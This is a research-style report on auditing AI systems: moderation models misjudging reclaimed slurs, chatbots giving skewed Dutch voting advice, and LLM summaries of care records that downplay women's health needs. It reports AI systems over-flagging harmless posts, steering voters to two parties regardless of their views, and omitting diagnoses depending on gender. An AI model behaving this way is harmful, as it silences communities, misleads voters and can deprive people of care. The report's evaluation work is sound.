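| Gemma 2 | Among the weakest on the short prompt | Rose | 25% → 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | Kappa of 0.04 on the n-word | Fell | 23% → 30% |
| WildLlama | No better than chance on the n-word | Fell | 28% → 5% |
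| Omni-Moderation | F1 slightly below GPT-4o's | Rose | 30% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | F1 of 0.45 on its standard policy | Rose to 0.64 | Gives no such label |
| LlamaGuard 3 | F1 0.01 above Llama 3.1's | Could not be steered | Gives no such label |
| WildGuard | F1 of 0, accuracy of 37% | Could not be steered | Gives no such label |
| Perspective | F1 near the bottom | Could not be steered | Gives no such label |

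Chance and Chang expected the general models to do better than the specialised ones but found no consistent difference. WildGuard's F1 is zero because it flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the definitions, were more accurate than the program that always prints "reclaimed".

The same program would have an F1 score of 0.74, because it finds every reclaimed post and 59% of the posts it calls reclaimed really are. A model can therefore raise its F1 by flagging less of everything, and ShieldGemma's probabilities suggest that its improvement from 0.45 to 0.64 came largely from doing so. The added statement lowered the probability it gave to a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The two drops were nearly equal for the n-word, and for the b-word the drop was larger for derogatory posts. A platform that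 made this change would remove fewer reclaimed posts but also miss more abuse.

### Why definitions changed the reasons more than the decisions

The models' written justifications changed a great deal under the longer prompt, which included definitions. With the short prompt, the models cited emoji, hashtags, playful language and similar features, and their reasons differed from slur to slur. With the longer prompt, the models used the same few words for all three slurs, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride", which came from the definition of reclaimed use. The word "reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, even became the most characteristic term in their reasons for calling uses of the n-word *derogatory*.

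A likely explanation is that the definitions gave the models terms to use but no evidence about the posts. They describe reclaimed use as an expression of pride or camaraderie among members of a group. Whether a post fits that description depends largely on who wrote it and for whom, which the text often doesn't reveal. A model can write "this expresses camaraderie" or "this shows no camaraderie" about the same post and appear to be applying the definition either way.

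Chance and Chang claim that definitions change the justification more than the decision. This is plausible, but they have no common scale for comparing the two. Justifications will nearly always repeat words from a prompt, and F1 gains of 0.11 to 0.27 in four systems are not small changes in decisions. There is better support for the finding that the definitions did not reliably help the systems tell reclaimed uses of slurs from other uses.

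Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, had eight open models judge 11,315 posts using a widely adopted definition of antisemitism. Similarly, adding a long list of examples to the definition did not reliably help, but it did help to tell the models what to look for in the post, such as sarcasm, criticism, or whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. When Patel and colleagues removed the instruction to compare the post with the definition, most models seemed to do slightly better. Chance and Chang tried only one longer prompt, so instructions like these might have helped more with reclaimed slurs than their definitions did.

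### How far the reference standard can be trusted

The annotators barely agreed with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the judgments for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for more than two raters. A value of 0.80 counts as high.

| Slur | Annotators' agreement on whether a use is reclaimed (alpha) | Systems' agreement with the annotators' majority (kappa) |
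|---|---|---|
| B-word | 0.211 | Highest of the three |
| F-word | 0.096 | Positive or negative, depending on the model family |
| N-word | −0.025 | At or below zero, except Llama 3.1 at 0.04 |

The slurs come in the same order in both columns, which matters for Chance and Chang's conclusion that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. If annotators agree no more often than chance, their majority label is nearly random, and even an excellent system would get a kappa near zero. The low scores for the n-word may therefore be due more to unreliable labels than to poor performance by the systems.

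Some evidence of over-flagging depends much less on the labels. WildGuard flagged nearly everything, regardless of how the annotators judged it. In Chance and colleagues' earlier test, Perspective never scored a post containing the n-word below 0.40 for "identity attack".

Annotators can disagree without being careless. For example, one took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another took it as nonsense. But each slur had at most nine annotators, and Chance and colleagues recruited them through networks for AI researchers, so their majority view can't represent a whole community.

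Converting the annotations to two labels adds another difficulty. Annotators had chosen between two kinds of reclaimed use and "neither", and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. But some of the b-word posts were about dogs, and some of the f-word posts were about cigarettes, as in British slang. The original questionnaire also asked separately whether each use was derogatory, and 58.5% of those answers were yes. That figure is hard to reconcile with a set in which 59% of posts are reclaimed, unless annotators often thought a post could be both. Chance and Chang acknowledge that members of a group sometimes use these words to insult one another.

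### What the systems were asked

The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group. Only the longer prompt told the models to assume this, so with the short prompt the models and the annotators were answering different questions. The longer prompt also replaced "content moderation assistant" with "expert in sociolinguistics". Because it made three changes at once, the audit can't separate their effects.

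Either of the other two changes could matter by itself. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that adding markers of the speaker's ethnicity flipped the hate-speech decisions of four language models. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used prompts to give models different personalities. Changing a single personality trait changed one model's labels for 63% of the posts in one dataset.

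Research on reclaimed language can reasonably assume that an author belongs to the group a slur targets. A platform could hardly assume this about every author, because doing so would also protect outsiders who use the slur as an attack. Platforms often don't know which groups their users belong to, and many users would object if a platform tried to find out.

Chance and Chang also had to convert the output of the specialised systems. They counted an "unsafe" flag from LlamaGuard or a "harmful request" flag from WildGuard as a judgment of "derogatory". But a post can be unsafe without being derogatory, for example because it threatens violence, and a derogatory joke between friends may break no rule. The conversion probably did limited damage for LlamaGuard, since nearly all its flags gave hate as the reason. But WildGuard's makers designed it mainly for messages to chatbots, and the posts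 were not requests. The earlier study had asked annotators whether they would want a model to report the post as hate speech if the author was in the group, and if not. That question is much closer to moderation, so the answers would have been a fairer standard for the flags.

The source of the Omni-Moderation results is also unclear. Chance and Chang report labels and written reasons from it, but Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, say the same OpenAI service returns scores and yes-or-no flags. The written reasons may have come from another component, in which case the steering results don't apply to the service that platforms use.

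The sample has only 100 posts per slur, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 10 points either way, and LlamaGuard's lead of 0.01 in F1 is too small to show that it performs better. The posts were also not a random sample from social media. Chance and colleagues picked texts that another classifier had scored as very toxic or not toxic, and 141 of the 300 came from DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool a hate-speech classifier.

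The models were also old by November 2026. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and all the open models in the test are small. Current models may recognise allusions that these missed, such as the paraphrase of a Noname song in a post that Perspective misjudged. Better models would still have to guess an author's identity if neither the post nor the platform supplied it.

### The same sentence in seven systems

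Fasching and Lelkes tested whether moderation systems treat identical text alike. They ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. Most sentences had the form "All [group] are [hateful phrase]" or "Some [group] are [hateful phrase]", split evenly between the two, and many ended with a call to action. The 125 groups included races, religions, occupations and political camps, some of them named by slurs. Every group appeared with every phrase, so the surrounding wording could not explain differences between groups.

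The seven systems' average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the systems' scores was above 0.2. For sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's averaged 0.417.

These gaps overstate how often the systems would reach different decisions, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in every system. OpenAI's service seems to flag posts above about 0.40, and Mistral's above 0.629. But different thresholds can't explain the results for positive sentences containing a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". With slurs against Black people, Claude's scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service were between 0.018 and 0.142. Claude evidently gave far more weight to the slur than to the praise, while OpenAI's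 service gave far more weight to the praise.

Fasching and Lelkes can't say which of the systems is right, because they had no independent judgments of the sentences. If a sentence has one correct label and two systems disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. Systems that agree can also be wrong, because models can share errors. For example, two copies of WildGuard would agree about every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's posts and misjudge all of them.

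Disagreement between models still matters to users. If two companies with identical published rules bought different software, the same sentence could stay up on one site and be removed from the other. The test sentences were all in English and built from templates, so they can't show how often this happens with real posts.

### When violations are rare

About 41% of the posts in the slur audit counted as derogatory. On a real platform, violations may be a small fraction of posts, in which case a model can have high accuracy even if many of its flags are wrong.

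On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 posts, 1% break the rules. The moderation system correctly classifies 95% of the posts that break the rules and 95% of those that don't. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 violations, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 permitted posts, or 49,500. Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged posts, about 16%, are violations.

A system that flagged nothing would correctly classify about 99% of these posts, so it would have higher accuracy than the system that classifies 95% correctly. Kappa ranks them correctly, with 0 for the system that flags nothing and about 0.26 for the 95% system. On a sample with equal numbers of violations and harmless posts, however, the 95% system would have a kappa of 0.90, so an auditor needs to know how common violations were in the test as well as how the system scored. To make half of the flags correct while catching as many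 violations, the platform would have to cut the rate of wrong flags on harmless posts from 5% to just under 1%.

Meta's figures are hard to interpret for this reason. In November 2026, Meta told the *Guardian* that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If human reviewers had wrongly removed 49,500 posts, 13% fewer would still be about 43,000. Readers can't work out how many legitimate posts the systems remove without knowing the number of mistakes and the mix of posts in the test.

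### Accuracy and legitimacy

In *Content Moderation by LLM*, Huang (2024) argues that research on language models in moderation has focused too much on accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, but reasonable people disagree on what that is in hard cases. Huang compares moderation with free speech cases in the US Supreme Court, where 26 of 43 decisions over 20 years had dissenting opinions. People don't treat those dissents as evidence that the court needs more accurate judges. The losing side can still accept a ruling if it got a hearing and the court explained its reasons.

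Platforms have a similar power over speech, but no constitution or election gives it to them. Huang thinks they have to earn legitimacy, which means giving users good reason to accept even decisions that go against them. This requires correct, fast and open decisions in easy cases, and a reasoned explanation and a chance for the user to take part in hard ones. Huang would use language models to separate hard cases from easy ones, gather context for human reviewers, explain decisions and help users contest them.

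Reclaimed slurs fit Huang's description of a hard case almost exactly, because the annotators agreed so little. But Chance and Chang's results raise a problem for the proposal that models should write the explanations. If a model can defend either decision with the same phrases from the policy, a fluent explanation may not give the user a real reason. An auditor could test for this by asking the model to defend the opposite decision and checking whether users find that explanation less convincing.

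Under Huang's distinction, accuracy still matters in the easy cases, and someone first has to decide which cases are easy. A model that confidently treats a reclaimed slur as an easy case of hate speech will never send it to a person for review.

There is still a strong case for using language models as moderators. Human reviewers disagree too, and a classifier trained on their labels learns the majority view. Language models can process a whole post, including irony and references between distant words, and most of the systems in the slur audit did better than Perspective. They can apply a new policy the same day and take over repetitive review of graphic material so that people don't have to see it. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. According to WYSU (2025), Meta said that language models were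 beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", and that using them to clear harmless posts left reviewers more time for likely violations.

Those advantages are greatest when the post itself contains what a moderator needs to know. For categories that depend on who is speaking, Chance and Chang recommend human review, along with policies that the affected communities help to write. Human review needs enough reviewers, and Meta employees told the *Guardian* that some teams have half the staff they once had. Meta says people will keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against a disabled account, but these are unlikely to include the removal of a single post over a reclaimed slur.

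## Voting advice: four chatbots compared with Dutch voting guides

The annotators who judged reclaimed slurs barely agreed, which left no firm standard for scoring the models. Voting advice is easier to score in countries with established online voting guides. The Dutch guides StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask voters roughly 30 questions about current issues and show which parties' positions are closest to their views. An auditor can give the same views to a guide and a chatbot and check whether they name the same party.

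The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP) compared chatbots' voting advice with that of Dutch voting guides shortly before the general election of 29 October 2025. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat.

### What the authority did and found

The AP gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for advice based on them, according to *Fact check*, a Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025). Fifteen parties held seats at the time (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025), so there would have been 3,000 profiles. The AP recorded which party ranked first and compared the results with those of the two guides.

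The four chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). If the four chatbots count equally, the other three averaged about 48%. The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The chatbots almost never put BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK first, even when the profile exactly matched the party's views.

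Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, told Euronews that one party on the left "sucked up all the votes" in its corner and one party on the right did the same. If so, the AP overstates slightly when it says that the chatbots named these two parties regardless of the user's question. Their advice seems to have reflected which side a voter was on, but little of the detail in the voter's views. A test of left-right slant could miss this fault, because a chatbot that sends every left-wing voter to GroenLinks-PvdA and every right-wing voter to the PVV favours neither side.

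It is less clear why the chatbots did this. The two parties were also forecast to win the most seats, so the chatbots may have picked well-known names. But they also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. AFP's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports that the AP attributed the faults to the way chatbots work, not to deliberate bias. However, the AP's test compared only outputs, which can't establish a cause. Van der Burgt himself said that neither the AP nor the public can work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer.

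### How to read the 56%

PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA came first in 56% of cases. This is not an error rate, because some of those profiles did belong to their voters. Judging the figure requires knowing how often the two parties should have come first.

PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA account for 400 of the 3,000 profiles (200 for each of 15 parties), or about 13%. A chatbot that always named the party a profile was built for would put one of these two first 13% of the time. The chatbots did so 56% of the time, so at least 43% of their advice named one of the two for a profile built for another party. The total share of wrong advice could be higher, because the chatbots may also have mismatched some of the 400 profiles or confused the other 13 parties with one another.

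The minimum depends on the mix of profiles. An auditor might instead have drawn profiles in proportion to each party's support. The second and third rows below are invented to show how the mix affects the minimum.

| Share of profiles that belong to the two parties | Least possible share of wrong advice, all four chatbots (56%) | Least possible share, the most extreme chatbot (80%) |
|---|---|---|
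| 13% (even spread over 15 parties) | 43% | 67% |
| 33% | 23% | 47% |
| 56% | 0% | 24% |

In the last row, the chatbots' overall result could in principle be perfect. The AP's even spread over 15 parties works well for testing whether a chatbot can recognise each party's voters, including those of small parties, but it is a poor guide to how many real voters would get bad advice, because real voters are not spread evenly.

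The gap is too large to be due to chance. The formula used earlier for failure rates gives a margin of less than 2 percentage points for 3,000 independent trials. The 200 profiles for one party probably resembled each other, which makes the true margin wider, but still far below 43 points.

### Voting guides as a reference standard

The guides give an independent answer for each profile. Without them, the AP could have shown only that chatbots name some parties more often than others, which could be because most voters agree with those parties. The guides are also open about their methods, so a party that thinks a guide has misplaced it can point to the question and dispute the placement.

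Whoever builds a voting guide still has to pick 30 issues out of hundreds, decide what each party's position is, and choose a rule for measuring closeness. These choices affect which party comes first, and the rule alone can change the winner. Suppose a guide has ten statements, each with a five-point scale. Party A gives exactly the voter's answer on six statements and the opposite extreme on the other four, while Party B is one point away on all ten. If the guide counts identical answers, A wins with six matches to none. If it adds up the distances, B wins with a total of 10 against A's 16.

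This objection does little to weaken the AP's most striking result. When a profile matches a party's views exactly, the distance is zero and the number of identical answers is at its maximum, so either rule puts that party first unless another party has the same answers. The guides' arithmetic is therefore a weak defence of a chatbot that almost never names the CDA to a voter who agrees with the party on everything. One could still argue that a guide chose the wrong issues or misread the party's programme.

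A voter may also have good reasons not to choose the party closest to their views. The AP says that Kieskompas and StemWijzer only show where the parties stand and don't give voting advice. By October 2025 all the other major parties had ruled out an alliance with the PVV, so a voter who agreed with the PVV but mainly wanted influence over the next government might sensibly have voted for another party. An adviser that took this into account would sometimes differ from the guides, but it would probably recommend the PVV less often than they do.

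### A full profile and a one-line question

The Dutch radio station BNR ran a test closer to ordinary use, since few people type their views on 30 issues into a chatbot. According to IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, 47 BNR employees asked four chatbots whom to vote for if they wanted the Netherlands to do well, and told the chatbots to name only one party.

ChatGPT named D66 three-quarters of the time, and Grok usually named the VVD. Both parties had rarely come first in the AP's test. Gemini's advice varied, partly because of the user's chat history, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to express a preference. The chatbots may have changed between the tests, but the questions were also very different. BNR's included almost nothing about the voter, so a chatbot had to rely on its own assumptions about what is good for the country. The AP gave the chatbots detailed voter profiles, which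 they mostly failed to use.

An auditor could test cases between these two by starting with a one-line question and adding the voter's views one at a time. If the advice moved closer to the guides' answer as views were added, users could get better advice by explaining their views more fully. The AP's finding about exact matches suggests that this would not help, at least for some parties.

Researchers also use voting guides to measure which positions a chatbot itself endorses. Janssen (2023) describes an experiment at Leiden University in which ChatGPT filled in StemWijzer and came out as left-liberal. The AP's test instead measures whether a chatbot can find the right party for somebody else, which a chatbot with strong leanings of its own might still do well.

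### Languages, interfaces and refusals

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) studied refusals like Copilot's in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*. They asked Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini questions in ten languages about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections.

A company can stop a chatbot from answering in two ways. It can train the model further, which the study calls passive moderation, or add a separate layer that blocks the answer and shows a fixed message, which the study calls active moderation. The code of Copilot's web page suggests that Microsoft added such a layer for election questions in May 2024. A test through the API could miss such a layer.

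To find out what triggers a refusal, Stanusch and colleagues changed one element of a prompt, for example "EU election" to "US election", and sent each version several times. They found major inconsistencies between languages. Auditors who test only in English could therefore report that a chatbot safely refuses election questions when it still answers voters in another language.

For their manual tests, they advise using a clean browser, a private window and a new conversation for each prompt, without logging in where possible. This makes results easier to compare, but it also removes the chat history that affected Gemini's advice in BNR's test. An auditor who wants to know what regular users see should also run some tests from accounts with a history.

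Refusals also complicate the scoring. Suppose a chatbot refuses 900 of 1,000 requests for advice and ranks one of two favoured parties first in 56 of the remaining 100. Those parties come first in 56% of its answers but in only 5.6% of all requests. An audit should report both figures for each language and interface, because the first measures the quality of the advice and the second measures how often that advice reaches voters who ask.

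The AP called on providers to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice, and van der Burgt compared this with how chatbots already refuse to help with improvised weapons. But a filter that blocked everything about elections would also block useful explanations. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Euronews that users of a voting guide may click at random when they don't understand a statement, whereas a chatbot can explain it. In the research Zhu described, participants without a university degree were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Zhu advises asking chatbots about parties but not for recommendations. An audit of a filter should therefore count the explanations it wrongly blocks as well as the recommendations it lets through.

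Some developers have built narrower tools. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched before Germany's election in February 2025, answers questions using party manifestos and flags points that a manifesto doesn't cover. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a Dutch chatbot that explains difficult terms using answers that researchers wrote in advance. This prevents it from inventing a party's position but limits it to questions the researchers foresaw.

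### Tests in 2026

The AP published a second test on 12 March 2026, six days before the Dutch municipal elections. It found that the chatbots ignored local parties, according to the headline in NL Times' *voting aid* listing. The chatbots included ChatGPT and Claude, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on Beeble's company blog. This resembles the earlier neglect of small national parties and may have a similar cause, since much less text exists about a party that runs in one town.

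The March test can't show whether the 56% had gone down, because each municipality has its own set of parties. In the 11 municipalities that were trying out a new ballot paper, the number of parties ranged from 4 to 18, according to an official plan attached to the letter to parliament *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (Heerma, 2026). With evenly spread profiles, any two parties should between them come first half the time in a town with 4 parties and 11% of the time in a town with 18.

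AI tools built for voting advice had trouble with local elections too. The website keus.nl used Claude to match voters with parties in their municipality. Local media reported that AI voting aids showed parties that didn't exist and asked about matters outside the council's control, according to the Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026), a briefing note for the interior minister. Most of the coverage concerned keus.nl, whose maker took it offline and called it an interesting experiment with too many flaws.

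The best evidence from 2026 on whether chatbots still favour particular parties in a national election comes from Denmark. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested several widely used models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on the news outlet Altinget's questionnaire for the 2022 general election. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice, and describes the models as centrist or left of centre.

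So favouritism of some kind persisted into the models of early 2026. The Danish result neither confirms nor refutes the more specific Dutch pattern, in which most of the advice went to one party on each side. The Danish questionnaire was also more than three years old and may have been in the models' training data. A much better check would be to rerun the AP's profiles on each new model, with updated party positions.

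### What the companies and the government did

The Dutch interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament in a March 2026 letter that officials had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about their responsibility for protecting elections. The letter reports continued contact but mentions no promise from either company and no reply to the AP's findings. Anthropic's chatbot was not in the October test. Officials also met Google, mainly about its search engine and other platforms, and Google confirmed that the search engine would keep referring people to the government's election website.

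The minister had few other options because no Dutch body had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids, according to written answers to a member of parliament in *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026). The government had also stayed out of voting guides altogether to remain neutral, though Heerma was considering whether it should help safeguard their reliability.

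The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the DSA, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to influence how people vote. The AP argues that chatbots giving voting advice should start to meet those requirements, for instance on accuracy and consistency. This argument is easier to make for a product like keus.nl, which existed only to match voters with parties, than for ChatGPT, which, as the AP points out, was not developed as a voting aid.

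### From skewed advice to changed votes

The AP, BNR and Copenhagen tests all measured what chatbots recommend. None of them tracked how people voted, so they can't show that the recommendations changed anyone's vote.

In a survey by de León, Votta and colleagues before the 2025 election, 10% of 1,220 Dutch citizens said they were likely to ask an AI chatbot about candidates, parties or election issues. The share was 17.2% among people aged 18 to 34 and 5.9% among those aged 55 and over. The researchers extrapolate this to about 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the whole population, including children, so the number of voters would be lower. The question also covered advice on election issues, which is much broader than asking whom to vote for.

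The effect on an election depends on the share of voters who ask a chatbot, the share of those who get the wrong party, and the share of those who then follow the advice against their earlier intention. This estimate uses 10% for the first share and the AP's minimum of 43% for the second, although both are probably too high for real voters. If one in ten of the misdirected voters followed the advice, 0.43% of all votes would change, or roughly two-thirds of a seat in the 150-seat parliament. If half of them did, about 2.2% would change, or just over three seats. The estimate therefore depends largely on how readily people follow a chatbot's advice, which the tests did not measure.

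Utrecht University says in a leaflet that people feel better informed after using an ordinary voting guide and are more likely to vote. But people who look up a voting guide may already be more interested in politics than people who don't. To measure a chatbot's effect on votes, researchers could randomly assign undecided voters to consult a chatbot, a voting guide or neither, and ask all of them after the election how they voted.

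## Care records: the same case summarised for a man and for a woman

Summaries of care records have no reference standard like the Dutch voting guides, because two good social workers would write them differently. An auditor can still run a paired test, which changes one detail of an input and compares the two outputs. If a model describes the same needs as more serious when the person is a man, the auditor has found a fault without having to define an ideal summary.

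Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran a paired test on real care records from London. Four language models summarised each record twice, once with the person described as a man and once as a woman. Meta's Llama 3 showed no measurable difference between the men's and women's summaries. Google's Gemma mentioned men's health problems more often and in plainer terms than women's.

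### Why the wording of a summary matters

Councils allocate care according to need, and care managers use care records to decide how urgent a case is. An electronic record can span decades, so staff can't read all of it, and people have come to avoidable harm because a worker didn't know about something in their file. A model's summary could help, but it may also become the only part of the file that a busy manager reads.

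Suppose the file describes a fall that broke a bone in someone's neck, and the summary mentions only "healthcare needs". The summary is true, so a check for false statements would pass it, but the manager may put the person lower in the queue. Meeting the person should correct some of the impressions such summaries give, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect this to correct them all.

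### How Rickman made the pairs

The records date from 2010 to 2020 and cover 3,046 older people in the care of one local authority. Rickman used the "pen portraits" that social workers write at assessments to describe a person's needs, and kept the 2,030 with at least 200 words. Rickman then removed near-duplicates, portraits of more than 500 words (too long for the available hardware) and those that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

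Llama 3 first reproduced each remaining portrait with the spelling and punctuation corrected, then wrote a second version with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", "she" became "he" and an "older lady" became an "older gentleman". A program rejected any pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences or in the number of words per sentence, not counting stop words and gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

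Rickman compared Gemma and Llama 3, both from 2024, with two models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model summarised each version under six length settings, from 50 tokens (words or parts of words) to no limit. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries.

### Counterfactual fairness

The test rests on a definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if it would treat them the same way in a world where their circumstances were identical but their gender, race or other protected characteristic was different. In symbols:

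P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every y

A is the protected characteristic, *a* is the person's actual value of it, and *a′* is another value. X is everything else known about the person, and Ŷ is the model's output. The left side is the probability of output *y* for the person as they are, and the right side is the probability of the same output if the characteristic alone changed.

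The definition compares probabilities because a model's output can vary between runs. A difference within one pair therefore doesn't establish bias, and the auditor has to show that the outputs differ systematically over many pairs.

Kusner and colleagues had outputs like insurance premiums in mind, which are easy to compare. Two summaries will almost never match word for word, so Rickman compared three features of them instead:

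- sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the text sounds according to a model trained to score this;
- themes, measured by counting words from lists for physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language (such as "rude" or "excessive");
- the frequency of every individual word.

A model could pass all three comparisons and still be unfair in a way they don't detect, such as in the order it presents a person's problems.

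### Checking the measuring tools for bias

A sentiment model may itself have a gender bias. If it scores any text about a woman 0.03 higher than the same text about a man, an auditor who used it would find a gap of 0.03 even in the output of a program that copied its input unchanged, and would wrongly attribute the gap to the program.

Rickman therefore ran three sentiment models on the original pairs before using them on any summaries. The two versions of each portrait describe the same needs in the same words, so a sound tool should score them alike. A model based on DistilBERT, a small language model, gave significantly different scores depending on gender, so Rickman dropped it. The other two, SiEBERT and Regard, showed no significant difference.

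This check removes one source of error, but the remaining tools may still not measure anything that matters to a care manager. SiEBERT was trained on texts such as reviews and tweets, and Regard was designed to detect bias against demographic groups. Their scores for the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09. As summaries got longer, Regard scored them as more positive and SiEBERT as more negative. It is also unclear which direction would be unfair, because a negative description that would hurt someone in a job reference may get them more help in a care record. Sentiment scores can therefore signal that the summaries differ, but identifying the difference requires comparing their wording.

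### What differed in the summaries

In this table, a positive sentiment gap means the women's summaries sounded more positive. The last column counts only words that passed two statistical tests, with a correction for the thousands of words compared.

| Model | Sentiment gap, SiEBERT | Sentiment gap, Regard | Physical-health terms, women / men | Words used at different rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
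| Gemma | 0.042 | 0.007 | 14,391 / 15,065 | 34 |
| Llama 3 | −0.006 (not significant) | −0.002 (not significant) | 13,696 / 13,618 | 0 |
| BART | 0.009 | −0.004 (not significant) | 6,735 / 6,734 | 21 |
| T5 | −0.010 | −0.005 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 2 |

SiEBERT labels each sentence as positive or negative, so Gemma's gap of 0.042 corresponds to about four more positive sentences per hundred in the women's summaries. Gemma also used 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women (3,623 versus 3,351) and 10% more terms for physical appearance.

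The wording differed most in how the summaries began. Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while a man's would start with the man. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Summaries for men more often used "unable" (373 times, compared with 276 for women), "complex" (167 and 105) and "disabled" (18 and 1). "Despite" was more common for women, often in sentences about how well they were managing.

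Some of Rickman's examples show what this can do to a summary. Both columns come from Gemma's summaries of the same case.

| As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
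| "a disabled individual" | "a wheelchair user" |

In the first three rows, a manager would probably think the man needed more help. The last row is less clear, since "wheelchair user" is more specific than "disabled" and arguably more useful. The word counts are also mixed, since Gemma used both "able" and "unable" more often for men.

If a diagnosis appears in only one of the two summaries, the model either omitted it from the other or invented it. Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term that was not in the original. Most of the gap therefore comes from omissions in the women's summaries.

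Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, describes the study as showing that Gemma turned women's physical problems into emotional ones. The published results don't support this, because Gemma used more mental-health terms for men. BART was the model that used "emotional" far more often for women (33 times, against 6 for men). BART also used "disabled" only for women, the reverse of Gemma's pattern, so an auditor can't assume that a new model will be biased in the same direction as an old one.

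### How large and how certain the gap is

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender (617 records at six lengths). The men's summaries contained one extra physical-health term for every five or six summaries, and one extra use of "complex" for about every 60. The average summary therefore differs very little by gender. The differences in the examples are much worse than the average, and anyone whose chest infection is left out of a summary could be badly affected.

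The models ran with their usual randomness, so chance could explain any single example, but it is a much less likely explanation for the overall pattern. Rickman repeated the test on about 400 artificial case notes, and again Gemma mentioned health more for men and Llama 3 showed no significant difference. This replication matters because the test for themes treated each word as a separate observation. Twelve summaries by each model came from the same record, so the words are not independent, and the test probably overstated how certain the theme results are.

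A test can also find "no significant difference" because it is too small to detect a real gap. For Llama 3, the published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.014 to 0.003 for the SiEBERT gap. Any real gap on that measure is therefore likely to be no more than a third the size of Gemma's.

Llama 3's result has another weakness, because the same model prepared the texts. It may treat two versions more alike when it wrote both of them, which an auditor could check by swapping the genders with a different model or a simple list of word replacements. The preparation is less likely to explain Gemma's gap, since the words on the theme lists appeared equally often in both versions. However, 59% of the male versions had gone through the extra swapping step, compared with 41% of the female ones. Adding the person's recorded gender to the sentiment analysis hardly changed the results, which suggests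 that this slight imbalance had little effect.

Nobody made a care decision in this study, so it doesn't show whether the wording affects those decisions. To test this, researchers could edit Gemma's two summaries of a case so that both describe a woman, then randomly assign social workers to read one or the other and recommend hours of care. Because both summaries would describe a woman, any difference in the recommendations would come from the summary's emphasis rather than the reader's own views about men and women. The study also has no summaries written by people, so it can't establish whether Gemma's are more or less even-handed than those of the staff whose work it would replace.

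### The tools social workers use

Rickman tested models rather than the products councils buy. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, it is unclear which models councils use, so a council can't tell from Rickman's results whether its own summaries downplay women's health needs as Gemma's did.

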